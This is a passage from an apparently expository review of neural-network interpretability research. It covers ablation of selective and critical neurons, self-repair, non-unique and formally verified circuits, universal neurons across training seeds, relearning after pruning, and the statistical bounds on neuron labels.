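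A network does not have to develop selective neurons. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty for selectivity to the training loss. The networks could do without selective neurons, and in some cases learning them had made performance worse. A network that does develop them may still depend on them, even though another network can solve the task without them.

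### Selective neurons that seem not to matter

In *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022), Hayne, Suresh and colleagues tested groups of units in four ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into 16 equal-sized groups by their selectivity for that class and their average activity. They trained a probe to recognise the class from each group, then zeroed the group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of 1,000 classes.

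The probes did best with the most selective groups, including units that responded to nearly everything except the class in question. But ablating highly selective groups often caused only small losses. The largest losses came from ablating units that were both selective and very active. Zeroing that group in one layer of AlexNet lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, while zeroing any group in any layer lowered the rank of "junco", a bird, by at most 60.

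Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes work as a guide to importance only because the units they select overlap with the units that matter. That is plausible, but activity appears to matter partly because the test zeroes units, which hardly changes a quiet unit, whatever information it carries. Units that respond to everything except bookcases tend to be quiet on pictures of bookcases, the only pictures used to measure the loss for that class. These units may keep the network from classifying other pictures as bookcases, which a test on bookcases can't detect.

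Similarly, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that a sparse-autoencoder feature's alignment with a probe for truth doesn't by itself predict whether ablating the feature changes a language model's true-or-false answers.

Damage to a language model can also be specific to one kind of task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares neurons selected for different domains in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In every domain, accuracy fell further when the researchers ablated that domain's neurons than when they ablated another domain's. This held whether they replaced the neurons' activations with zeros, means or values from a contrasting input.

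### Copies and spare capacity

Dropout, a common training technique, can encourage a network to store the same information in several neurons. It turns off a random subset of neurons at each training step, so a network that relies on one neuron for a piece of information repeatedly loses it. Morcos and colleagues argue that a network with enough capacity can protect against this by copying the information to several neurons, but that dropout does not encourage more copies than the dropout rate requires.

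Their results fit this. They trained networks on digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Each network lost little accuracy until the share of neurons they ablated reached about its dropout rate. Beyond that point, accuracy dropped quickly in networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels, and much more slowly in networks trained on correct labels.

The difference between the two kinds of network probably reflects spare capacity. Memorising random labels uses more of a network's capacity than learning a real pattern, so a random ablation is more likely to hit something the network depends on. The same relationship appeared without random labels. Among 200 networks with the same design and training photographs, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. A good network may therefore appear to have few critical neurons because it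 uses little of its capacity.

Some language models spread a feature over so many neurons that testing them one at a time is uninformative. In a small model built with logic-like units, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) identifies a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating it changed next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), because many other units carried the same distinction. The paper recommends ablating a direction, which is a weighted combination of activations, to remove the feature from all those units at once. This shows whether the model uses the feature but does not produce a list of critical neurons.

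### Self-repair or a standing counterweight

Researchers first described self-repair in attention heads. In GPT-2-small, some heads copy the right name into the answer, such as "John" in the sentence about Mary and John. When these heads are ablated, backup heads start copying the name, and other heads that had been suppressing it weaken. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, and found late feed-forward layers that suppress the model's top choice of word.

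*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Rushing and Nanda, attributes part of self-repair to normalisation, a step that rescales the hidden state to a standard size. If an ablation shrinks the hidden state by 10%, rescaling makes every remaining contribution about 11% larger, including any remaining evidence for the right answer. The paper attributes another part to a few late neurons that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is removed. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

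*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that most of what looks like repair is already happening before the ablation. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron subtracts half of whatever the first one outputs. Together they add 0.5. Zeroing the first neuron removes both its contribution and the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.5. A researcher who calculated the first neuron's contribution from its weights would expect a fall of 1 and conclude that the model had repaired half the damage, even though the later neuron is following the same rule as before. The paper calls such a neuron a counterweight.

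A backup that switches on when the main component fails should stay flat as the signal weakens and then jump. A counterweight should respond in proportion. To tell them apart, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact. If a neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, a replacement value v has the dose

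λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron intact, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the partner's value. If the neuron outputs 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, zeroing it on the true statement is a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does. Zero ablation therefore gives each pair of statements a different dose, which the researcher hasn't chosen.

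In each model, the answer depended heavily on one or two neurons. Giving them their partner's values reduced the gap between the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%. This overstates the effect of removing their signal, because the swap also adds evidence for the wrong answer. If the effect is linear, removing the signal (a dose of 0) would reduce the gap by about half as much.

Ahmad and colleagues then examined 81 later units, some of them neurons and others directions calculated from the weights. For doses between −1 and 1 they fitted

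contribution to the right answer = own + γ · λ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dosed neurons. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, with the false discovery rate controlled at 5%. Of these, 52 were counterweights, with a negative slope, and 16 passed the signal on. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at doses held out from the fit, depending on the model. The weights alone also gave some indication of which units would respond most, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82.

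This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these units, but it doesn't show what causes self-repair in general. The test covers one task and one word of output. The researchers also chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about other neurons. In GPT-2-small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, all of them counterweights. The other three may need another explanation.

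They also found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response. That doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because replacing a neuron's activation with another natural value doesn't necessarily shrink the hidden state, while deleting a component often does.

Duplicates and counterweights need different corrections. Removing all the duplicates together shows how important they are. In the example, removing only the counterweight raises the score from 0.5 to 1, which shows that it normally cancels part of the first neuron's contribution. The fall of 0.5 measured when the first neuron is removed is therefore a fair estimate of what the model gains from it, though it underestimates the neuron's direct contribution. A researcher who treated all self-repair as hidden redundancy would overrate neurons whose effects are normally cancelled by others.

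### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Several different circuits can also reproduce the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted these circuits in a network small enough to check exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data. They then tried to explain each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in a way that fitted its activations. They found an average of 535.8 such explanations per circuit, or 45,543 altogether.

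Starting from candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that implement them gave no unique answer either. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results, then tested each match by swapping activations between inputs and checking that the output changed as it would under that algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different placements in the network.

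The count of 85 somewhat exaggerates the disagreement because it includes circuits that contain smaller working circuits. In the four-neuron network, six sets of neurons are sufficient when the replacement value is zero, but four of them only add unnecessary neurons to {a1, a3} or {a2, a3}. Still, keeping only the smallest circuits leaves more than one explanation in both the XOR network and the four-neuron network.

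Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. These counts may be too low, because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

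They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 working circuits. So realistic data doesn't remove the problem, though they could search only tiny layers, and nobody can do the same count in a large language model.

Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps someone control it. Whether this is enough depends on the purpose. For example, the circuit {a1, a3} predicts every answer of the four-neuron network. But if someone tried to stop the network from recognising positive reviews by zeroing only a1, the neuron that carries the information in that circuit, the network's answers would not change.

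### Circuits with a proof

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, respond to part of this problem with stricter tests. Researchers usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs, and it may fail on an input only slightly different from those. Hadad and colleagues instead require

distance between circuit(z) and network(z) ≤ δ

for every input z within a small distance of the chosen examples. This is a continuous region with infinitely many inputs, so testing them one at a time is impossible.

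They use a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output from limits on its input. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. If the verifier proves that they can't, the result holds for every input within the limits and involves no sampling error. The search starts from the full network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal if the circuit still passes.

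They compared this with the same search using ordinary sampled tests, on four small image networks of the kind used in verification competitions. The parts are neurons for MNIST and filters for the other three datasets. Each figure is an average over 100 batches of images.

| Dataset | Parts in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Parts in verified circuit | Time per verified circuit |
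|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (images from a taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits held, as the method guarantees, and they needed at most about three extra parts on average. The sampled searches took less than a second, but on CIFAR-10, verification took about 13,000 times as long.

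A second requirement, from Hadad and colleagues, is that the circuit must work with any activations that the neurons outside it could have on inputs in a given region. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by setting those neurons to zero or their means passed this test. Verified circuits of similar size all passed, but took up to 90 minutes each.

This requirement changes the smallest circuit in the four-neuron network. When neurons outside the circuit are set to zero, {a1, a3} is sufficient. But if a2 can take its value from another review, it can make the network classify a negative review as positive, so the circuit must include both a1 and a2. It can leave out a3, which is 1 for every review. The stricter test therefore leaves only one smallest circuit, {a1, a2}, which contains both duplicates even though the intact network would still work if either one were removed.

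### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues also prove how small the circuits are, using four definitions of "minimal". Their example network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, and combines the outputs of six parts by XOR. Part v1 outputs x2, v2 and v3 output x1, v4 and v5 output x1 XOR x2, and v6 always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the whole network outputs x2.

| Grade | What it requires | Example |
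|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is indispensable to the circuit | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the circuit | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or combination of parts breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v1 |

The circuit {v1, v2, v3} shows why testing parts one at a time isn't enough. Removing v2 or v3 alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves it working because their effects cancel out.

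A weaker grade of minimality takes fewer tests. For a network with 1,000 parts, a binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit in about 10 tests. Guaranteeing local minimality can take up to about a million. The simple one-pass search needs 1,000 tests, and it guarantees a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. The XOR example isn't monotonic, because {v1} works but adding v2 breaks it.

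Hadad and colleagues prove that combining their two requirements makes the test monotonic under two conditions. The region that supplies the replacement activations must include the region of inputs, and any mixture of activations from two inputs must be a combination that a single input can produce. The second condition is hard to meet. It fails for the duplicates a1 and a2, which never take different values. Taken literally, it also fails across the layers of an ordinary network, because one layer's activations determine the next layer's, so the two can't be mixed freely. The test may still be monotonic without this condition, as it is in the four-neuron network, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

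### Blocking sets

A blocking set is a group of parts whose removal leaves no working circuit among the rest. When removed neurons are set to zero, the four-neuron network has two minimal blocking sets, {a3} and {a1, a2}. Its minimal circuits are {a1, a3} and {a2, a3}. Each of these circuits shares at least one neuron with each blocking set.

This holds for any monotonic test. If a circuit contained no member of some blocking set, it would still work after that set was removed, which contradicts the definition of a blocking set. If a group of parts includes a member of every blocking set, the parts outside the group can't form a blocking set, so the group contains a working circuit and, because the test is monotonic, works too. The smallest circuit is therefore the smallest group that includes a member of every blocking set. Computer scientists call this a minimum hitting set. Finding one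 is hard in the worst case, but existing programs often do it quickly.

Hadad and colleagues use this to search for the smallest circuit. In the four-neuron network, the search would go as follows:

1. Remove each neuron alone. Only removing a3 breaks the network, so {a3} is a blocking set.
2. The smallest group that includes a member of {a3} is a3 itself. It doesn't work alone, so the search continues.
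3. Remove each pair that doesn't contain a3. Only {a1, a2} breaks the network.
4. The smallest groups that include a member of both blocking sets are {a1, a3} and {a2, a3}. Either one works, and the search has proved that no smaller circuit exists.

Two equally good circuits meet even the strictest grade of minimality, so the explanation isn't unique. But the list of minimal blocking sets is unique, and both circuits can be derived from it. Readers given that list could see that a3 is indispensable and that a1 and a2 can replace each other, which neither circuit shows by itself.

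Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets with up to three members. The hitting sets gave a lower limit on the size of any working circuit, and in some runs the one-pass search had already found a circuit of that size, which proves that no smaller circuit would work. This was the slowest of their methods, and it can't yet be used on large language models. A search that stops at three members would also miss the set of four neurons whose joint removal wrecked Llama-3.2-1B.

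## Whether findings survive fine-tuning and training again

A list of blocking sets describes one set of weights, so it may not hold after training changes them. Researchers can test whether a finding about critical neurons survives in three ways. They can continue training the same network, for example by fine-tuning it for a particular use, and see whether the same neurons stay critical. They can train a new network from a different seed, which gives it different starting weights. Or they can remove the critical neurons and train the rest of the network. A finding may pass one of these tests and fail the others.

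### Matching neurons between networks

After fine-tuning, neuron 10 in a layer is still recognisably neuron 10, because training has only adjusted the weights it already had. Between networks trained from different seeds, the number means nothing. A feed-forward layer computes

output = W_out · f( W_in · x + b )

where each hidden neuron has one row of W_in, one entry of b and one column of W_out, and f acts on each neuron separately. If someone swaps two rows of W_in, the same two entries of b and the same two columns of W_out, every output stays exactly the same. A layer with n hidden neurons therefore has n! orderings that compute the same function, and the random starting weights determine which one training produces. The coordinates of the hidden state, which Qin and colleagues count as neurons, can also trade places, provided that every layer makes the same swap.

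Comparing two lists of critical neurons by neuron number therefore can't show that the networks differ. Two lists of 10 neurons picked at random from 1,000 share 10 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.1 neurons on average, because each neuron on the first list has a 10-in-1,000 chance of being on the second. The critical neurons of two networks would overlap about as little even if the networks were identical except for the order of their neurons. Chance overlap grows quickly with the length of the lists, and two random lists of 100 would share 10 neurons on average.

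Researchers usually match neurons between two networks by their activations. They run both networks on the same text, record every neuron's activation at every token, and pair each neuron with the one in the other network whose activations correlate most with its own.

Matching neurons by correlation has limits, as the four-neuron network shows. The first section described a hypothetical second round of training after which the output depended on a2 and a4, and a1 was idle. Since a1, a2 and a4 all equal h, each of them correlates perfectly with all three in the other network, including the idle one. The constant a3 has no match, because correlation is undefined for a neuron that never varies. Two matched neurons are active on the same inputs, but one network may depend on its neuron while the other does not.

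### Universal neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied this kind of matching to GPT2-small and GPT2-medium. They ran five networks of each size, with the same design and training data but different seeds, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one network, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four.

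A high correlation isn't enough, because the best of tens of thousands of candidates will look fairly good by chance. Two networks can also hold the same information without storing it in the same single neurons. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them, and calculated

excess correlation = average over the other four networks of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

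A neuron counted as universal if its average best correlation with real neurons exceeded its average best correlation with mixtures by more than 0.5. For example, a neuron with averages of 0.85 for real neurons and 0.30 for mixtures has an excess of 0.55, so it counts as universal.

By this rule, 4.16% of neurons were universal in GPT2-small, 1.23% in GPT2-medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. The rule also doesn't require one-to-one matches, so several neurons in one network can have the same best match in another. This matters because many of the universal neurons were near-duplicates, including 105 that respond to the beginning of a text.

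The universal neurons tended to have large weights and to activate rarely but strongly. Many responded to something simple, such as a particular word, a comma just before the current token, or a position in the text. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there was a universal neuron that responded to that letter. A universal neuron with a good match in one network usually had a good match in all four, since its best and worst matches differed by only about 0.1 on average.

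It isn't clear why GPT2-small has a larger share of universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as networks grow. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests another explanation. The best correlation with random mixtures may rise faster with size than the best correlation with neurons, which would lower the excess in larger networks. But Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT2-small (12 layers of 3,072) and less than a third of its share of universal neurons, so size can't be the whole explanation.

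Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, studied when universal neurons appear by comparing five GPT-2-small networks after 25%, 50% and 75% of training, using 5 million tokens. They compared the networks in pairs, so a neuron could count as universal even if it matched a neuron in only one other network.

| Training steps | Universal if the excess must exceed 0.6 | If it must exceed 0.5 | If it must exceed 0.4 |
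|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

The threshold affects the share much more than the extra training does. Most of the universal neurons were already there at the first checkpoint, so they must have appeared in the first quarter of training, but the study can't show when in that quarter.

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. If neurons were labeled universal at random each time, only about 6% would keep the label. Persistence was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the early middle ones. This comparison follows each network through its own training, so each neuron keeps its index and doesn't need to be matched between checkpoints.

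This evidence doesn't show that universal neurons are critical, so Nandan and colleagues tested that by setting them to zero and measuring the rise in loss and the shift in the model's predicted probabilities. Both were substantial, especially for neurons in the first layer. Zeroing non-universal neurons had little effect.

The comparison is hard to interpret because the size of the second group is uncertain. Nandan and colleagues say they ablated all non-universal neurons, but elsewhere they call these neurons a control group, which could mean a sample of equal size. If they zeroed all of them, GPT-2-small can do without about 94% of its neurons, which would be very surprising. If they zeroed a small sample, the result is easier to believe. They also tried only zero as a replacement value, so some of the damage could come from removing constants, as with a3. The experiment is still reasonable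 evidence that universal neurons matter more on average than others, but it tests them as a group, so it can't show that any one of them is critical.

### The same function in different neurons

Two networks can work in the same way even if few of their neurons are universal. They can perform the same step with different numbers of neurons, or spread it over different mixtures of neurons, and a search for matching pairs would miss both cases.

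Some of the best evidence for this comes from the five versions of GPT2-medium that Gurnee and colleagues studied, each trained from a different random seed. In all five, neurons that promote a particular group of next words became more common from about halfway through the layers, and neurons that suppress such groups outnumbered them near the end. The pattern was very similar across the versions, even though only about 1% of individual neurons had counterparts in the others.

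*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes something similar in four small language models trained from different seeds. It maps tokens according to how sensitive parts of the model are to them, and the large-scale shape of the map was much the same in all four. During training, the part of the map that contains spacing tokens went through a stage in two of the models that it skipped in the other two. The comparison is rough, because the researchers studied only one seed closely.

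Networks can also differ in parts larger than neurons. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2-small and in each of five networks that differ only in seed. For each network, the researchers tested all 16,384 subsets of those heads on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. They conclude that "Behavior does not fix the circuit", meaning that two networks can do the task equally well with different circuits.

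Circuits can also change while one network trains. The same researchers followed a language model through the second half of its training and found that the smallest set of heads passing their threshold grew from two to three, then shrank back to two. The size of the smallest set is sensitive because a tiny change can push a set just above or below the threshold. *Position* (2026) describes similar earlier work, in which the general mechanism stayed consistent over training while the neurons involved fluctuated considerably. It also cites a 2025 study by Rivière and Trott, who found that the heads most responsible for distinguishing the senses of a word were in different layers depending on the random seed.

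Sparse-autoencoder latents are an alternative to looking for matching neurons, but they also depend on the seed because the autoencoder is itself a trained network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model fixed and retrained only the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained from different seeds, each with about 131,000 latents for one feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Enkhbayar's 129 latents came from a single autoencoder, so many of them might have no close counterpart in a second one.

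The latents that recur seem to matter most. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a newly trained autoencoder. Stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms. Together, though, the unstable latents covered low-dimensional subspaces (sets of directions) that recurred across seeds, so they were not pure noise. Each autoencoder divided the same subspace into latents differently.

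Reproducibility also depends on the size of the autoencoder. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93.3% between seeds for an autoencoder with 15 latents. A very coarse description of a layer may therefore be reproducible even when a fine one isn't.

Single coordinates hardly correspond across different language models. *SharedSAE* (2026) paired hidden-state coordinates from several models by their best correlation, and the median correlation was only 0.14. It also trained one autoencoder for four models, and 27,514 of the autoencoder's 32,768 latents were active in at least two of them. Joint training encourages this sharing, so the result is weaker evidence than a match between latents learned separately. Still, it suggests that models can have features in common when their coordinates don't correspond.

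### The same critical neurons after fine-tuning

Qin and colleagues tested whether critical neurons stay critical when a network's weights change. They started with the three critical neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the seven in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then masked the neurons with the same index numbers in related models.

| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
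| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 5.50 | 51,351 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 6.48 | 22,315 |
| Meta-Llama-3-70B | 7 | 4.35 | 33,289,073 |
| Meta-Llama-3.1-70B | 7 | 4.25 | 21,410,523 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.54 | 3,850,230 |

The search found the neurons in the instruction-tuned models, but the collapse was even greater in the base models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-72B, so its three critical neurons were already critical before fine-tuning and remained so afterward.

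Qin and colleagues conclude that critical neurons are "fundamental architectural properties". This goes too far, because the models in each family have the same architecture and almost certainly share inherited weights. The result is itself strong evidence of that inheritance. If Meta had trained Llama-3.1-70B from new random weights, the seven positions taken from Llama-3.3 would have corresponded to arbitrary neurons, and masking them would have been extremely unlikely to raise perplexity five-million-fold. Masking even 1,000 random neurons had no comparable effect in the large models they tested.

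A Llama trained from a new seed would not have that inheritance, so the test can't show how many critical neurons it would have, if any, or whether they would resemble the present ones.

Qin and colleagues masked the old set in each relative without searching for a new one, so their test also doesn't show that the smallest critical set stays the same under fine-tuning. Masking the old set can still break a fine-tuned network even if some of the neurons in it are no longer necessary. Their separate searches on related models found sets of different sizes. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Llama-70B from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the search found three critical neurons in it but seven in its parent. It found 45 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 28 in a DeepSeek model built on the same base model. Qin and colleagues don't report whether the larger sets contain the smaller ones.

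There is some indirect evidence about new seeds. The search found a small critical set in all 21 models, and Meta, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba trained theirs separately. Most of these sets were in the first and last layers, mainly in the down-projection. So this kind of weakness probably recurs when someone trains a new model, although the same neurons can't recur. But the 21 models aren't all independent, since six are DeepSeek models descended from Qwen and Llama. Running the search on the five GPT-2 networks that differ only in seed would be a much more direct test and would take little compute.

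### Training after removal

A neuron can be critical to a trained network and still be replaceable through further training. Removing a1 and a2 from the four-neuron network makes it classify every review as negative. If training then resumes, raising the weight of the idle neuron a4 from 0 to 2 can restore perfect accuracy. Unlike self-repair, which happens within a single run with fixed weights, this recovery requires training.

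Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied such recovery in three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They fine-tuned the models to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked the neurons by the difference between their average activation on place names and on other words, as in Antverg and Belinkov's simplest ranking. Judging by how the paper numbers them, these neurons are the 768 coordinates of the hidden state at each layer. They set the weights of the top-ranked half of the neurons to zero and retrained the models on the same labelling task.

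The scores below are F1 scores for all kinds of names, averaged over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
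| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

After pruning, DistilBERT regained almost all of its performance within two epochs of retraining. In a separate run, its score on place names alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049 after pruning and recovered to 0.941 within two epochs. Pruning the neurons for personal names gave similar results.

The experiment is a weak test of whether the pruned neurons were critical, although recovery after such heavy damage is impressive. In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did more harm than pruning the place-name neurons. Lo and colleagues say this matches expectations, but if the ranking had found the neurons that the task depends on, one would expect pruning those to do more harm. They report no random comparison for DistilBERT, where losing any half of the neurons might have been disastrous. Pruning also hurt DistilBERT about as much on names in general as on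 place names, so the damage wasn't specific to place names.

DistilGPT2 scored better at the end than at the start. Lo and colleagues suggest that pruning and relearning might improve a model, but they had trained the original for only three epochs. An unpruned copy trained for eight more epochs might have improved just as much.

They also report that the concept moved to earlier layers. They ranked the neurons again after retraining and counted how many of the top half were in each layer. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share fell from 22% to 9%, and the share in layer 4, two layers earlier, rose from 14% to 20%.

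Pruning alone could produce much of this shift. Lo and colleagues pruned the same neurons they had counted in the original model, so if the last layer had 22% of them, it lost about 77% of its neurons and was left with only 6.5% of the surviving neurons. After retraining, it had 9% of the neurons most associated with place names, which is more than its share of the survivors. By the same calculation, the last three layers had 31% of the surviving neurons and 45% of those most associated with place names. The paper describes an adjustment for pruned neurons, but the figures add up to 100% across the layers, so they may be unadjusted. If they are, neurons associated with place names were still disproportionately common in the later layers, to the extent that enough neurons remained there.

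The other two models don't clearly support a move to earlier layers either. For DistilGPT2, the last layer's share of the top neurons falls from 25.8% before pruning to 7.8% afterwards in the concept-pruning table. But in the random-pruning table, the same layer has 7.0% before pruning, and the other figures for the intact model also resemble the "after" column of the concept-pruning table. That table's two columns may be swapped, in which case the concept moved towards the last layer. In GPT-2, the last layer's share rose from 0.8% to 11.2%.

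The surviving neurons that took over the concept may have been "primed" for it. In DistilBERT, the neurons most associated with place names after retraining had tended to respond to related words before pruning. Lo and colleagues treat this link cautiously because the scores varied widely. Their results for personal names partly conflict with it. After retraining, the last two layers had the strongest association with personal names, but their neurons' preferred words had the least in common with their preferred words before pruning.

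Relearning may be fast because the surviving neurons still carry the information, as a4 does, so training only has to connect them to the output. If pruning had removed the information altogether, the network would have to learn it again from the inputs, which should take longer. Every place name in the training data was labelled, so the experiment shows that a network can relearn a concept when it is taught that concept again. It doesn't show whether the concept would return during training on something unrelated, which matters more to anyone who wants to remove a dangerous ability permanently.

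### What the statistical bounds cover

The guarantees in the earlier sections, including the Hoeffding bound, NeuCEPT's precision bound and Hadad and colleagues' proofs, all assume fixed weights, so none of them covers these tests. After fine-tuning, a researcher would have to repeat the analysis on the new weights to get a guarantee for them.

Anani and colleagues report that their certified circuits are highly stable across 40 seeds, with an average Jaccard index of 0.973 over 100 ImageNet classes. Those seeds determine which examples the method deletes. The image classifier is the same every time, so the result doesn't show whether the circuits would survive training it again.

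A bound that covers retraining would have to treat each training run as one observation. If a finding holds in a share p of the networks that a training recipe could produce, the chance that it holds in all of n independent runs is pⁿ. When it does hold in all n, a researcher can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.05^(1/n).

| Training runs, all showing the finding | Lowest share of runs consistent with this at 95% confidence |
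|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

The researcher must specify the finding and the rule for matching neurons before looking at the training runs. Both studies of universal neurons used five seeds, which could support only a modest claim about the next network. Most searches for critical neurons examine a single network, which supports almost no claim about the next one.

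## Whether the label given to a neuron is right

Someone who selects a neuron usually also wants a label for what it responds to, such as "waterfalls". Bounds on the selection, such as NeuCEPT's, don't cover whether that label is right.

### How researchers make and score labels

One approach chooses each neuron's label from a list of concepts. Network Dissection (2017) uses pictures in which people have marked the concepts, and labels each neuron with the concept whose marked regions best match the places where the neuron is active. CLIP-Dissect (2023) needs no marked pictures, because the model CLIP estimates how well each concept on the list fits each picture.

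In the other approach, a language model writes the label. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to summarise the text that most strongly activated each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its label alone, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes the matching approach mathematically. Let f(x) be the neuron's activation on an input x, and c(x) the probability that a concept is present in x. The label is the concept on the list with the highest similarity, sim(f, c). If f(x) and c(x) are both reduced to yes or no, several similarity measures can be used.

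The table shows four of them applied to two cases that Yan and colleagues simulated, one with an ordinary concept that appears in 5% of images and one with a rare concept that appears in 0.1%. In both cases, the neuron is active on 5% of images.

| Similarity | What it measures | Ordinary concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Images on which neuron and concept agree, as a share of all images | 96% | 95% |
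| Precision | Share of the images activating the neuron that show the concept | 60% | 2% |
| Recall | Share of the images showing the concept that activate the neuron | 60% | 90% |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Images with both, divided by images with either | 43% | 2% |

The two have nearly the same accuracy, although the rare concept is a terrible label for its neuron. A label that applied to no image would also be 95% accurate, because the neuron is inactive on 95% of images.

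### A bound on the match between neuron and label

Researchers can measure similarity only on a sample of inputs, called the probing dataset. The generalisation gap is the most by which the sample overstates the true similarity of any concept on the list. Yan and colleagues bound the error in both directions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every concept c in the list C satisfies

| sample similarity − true similarity | ≤ r(δ / |C|)

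where r(δ) is the margin of error for a single concept at confidence 1 − δ, and |C| is the number of concepts. The argument is the same as for the Hoeffding bound on ablation effects. For accuracy on n inputs, the margin is

r(δ) = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

As with the ranking of neurons, the errors of two estimates can add up, so the chosen label is at most 2r worse than the best one on the list.

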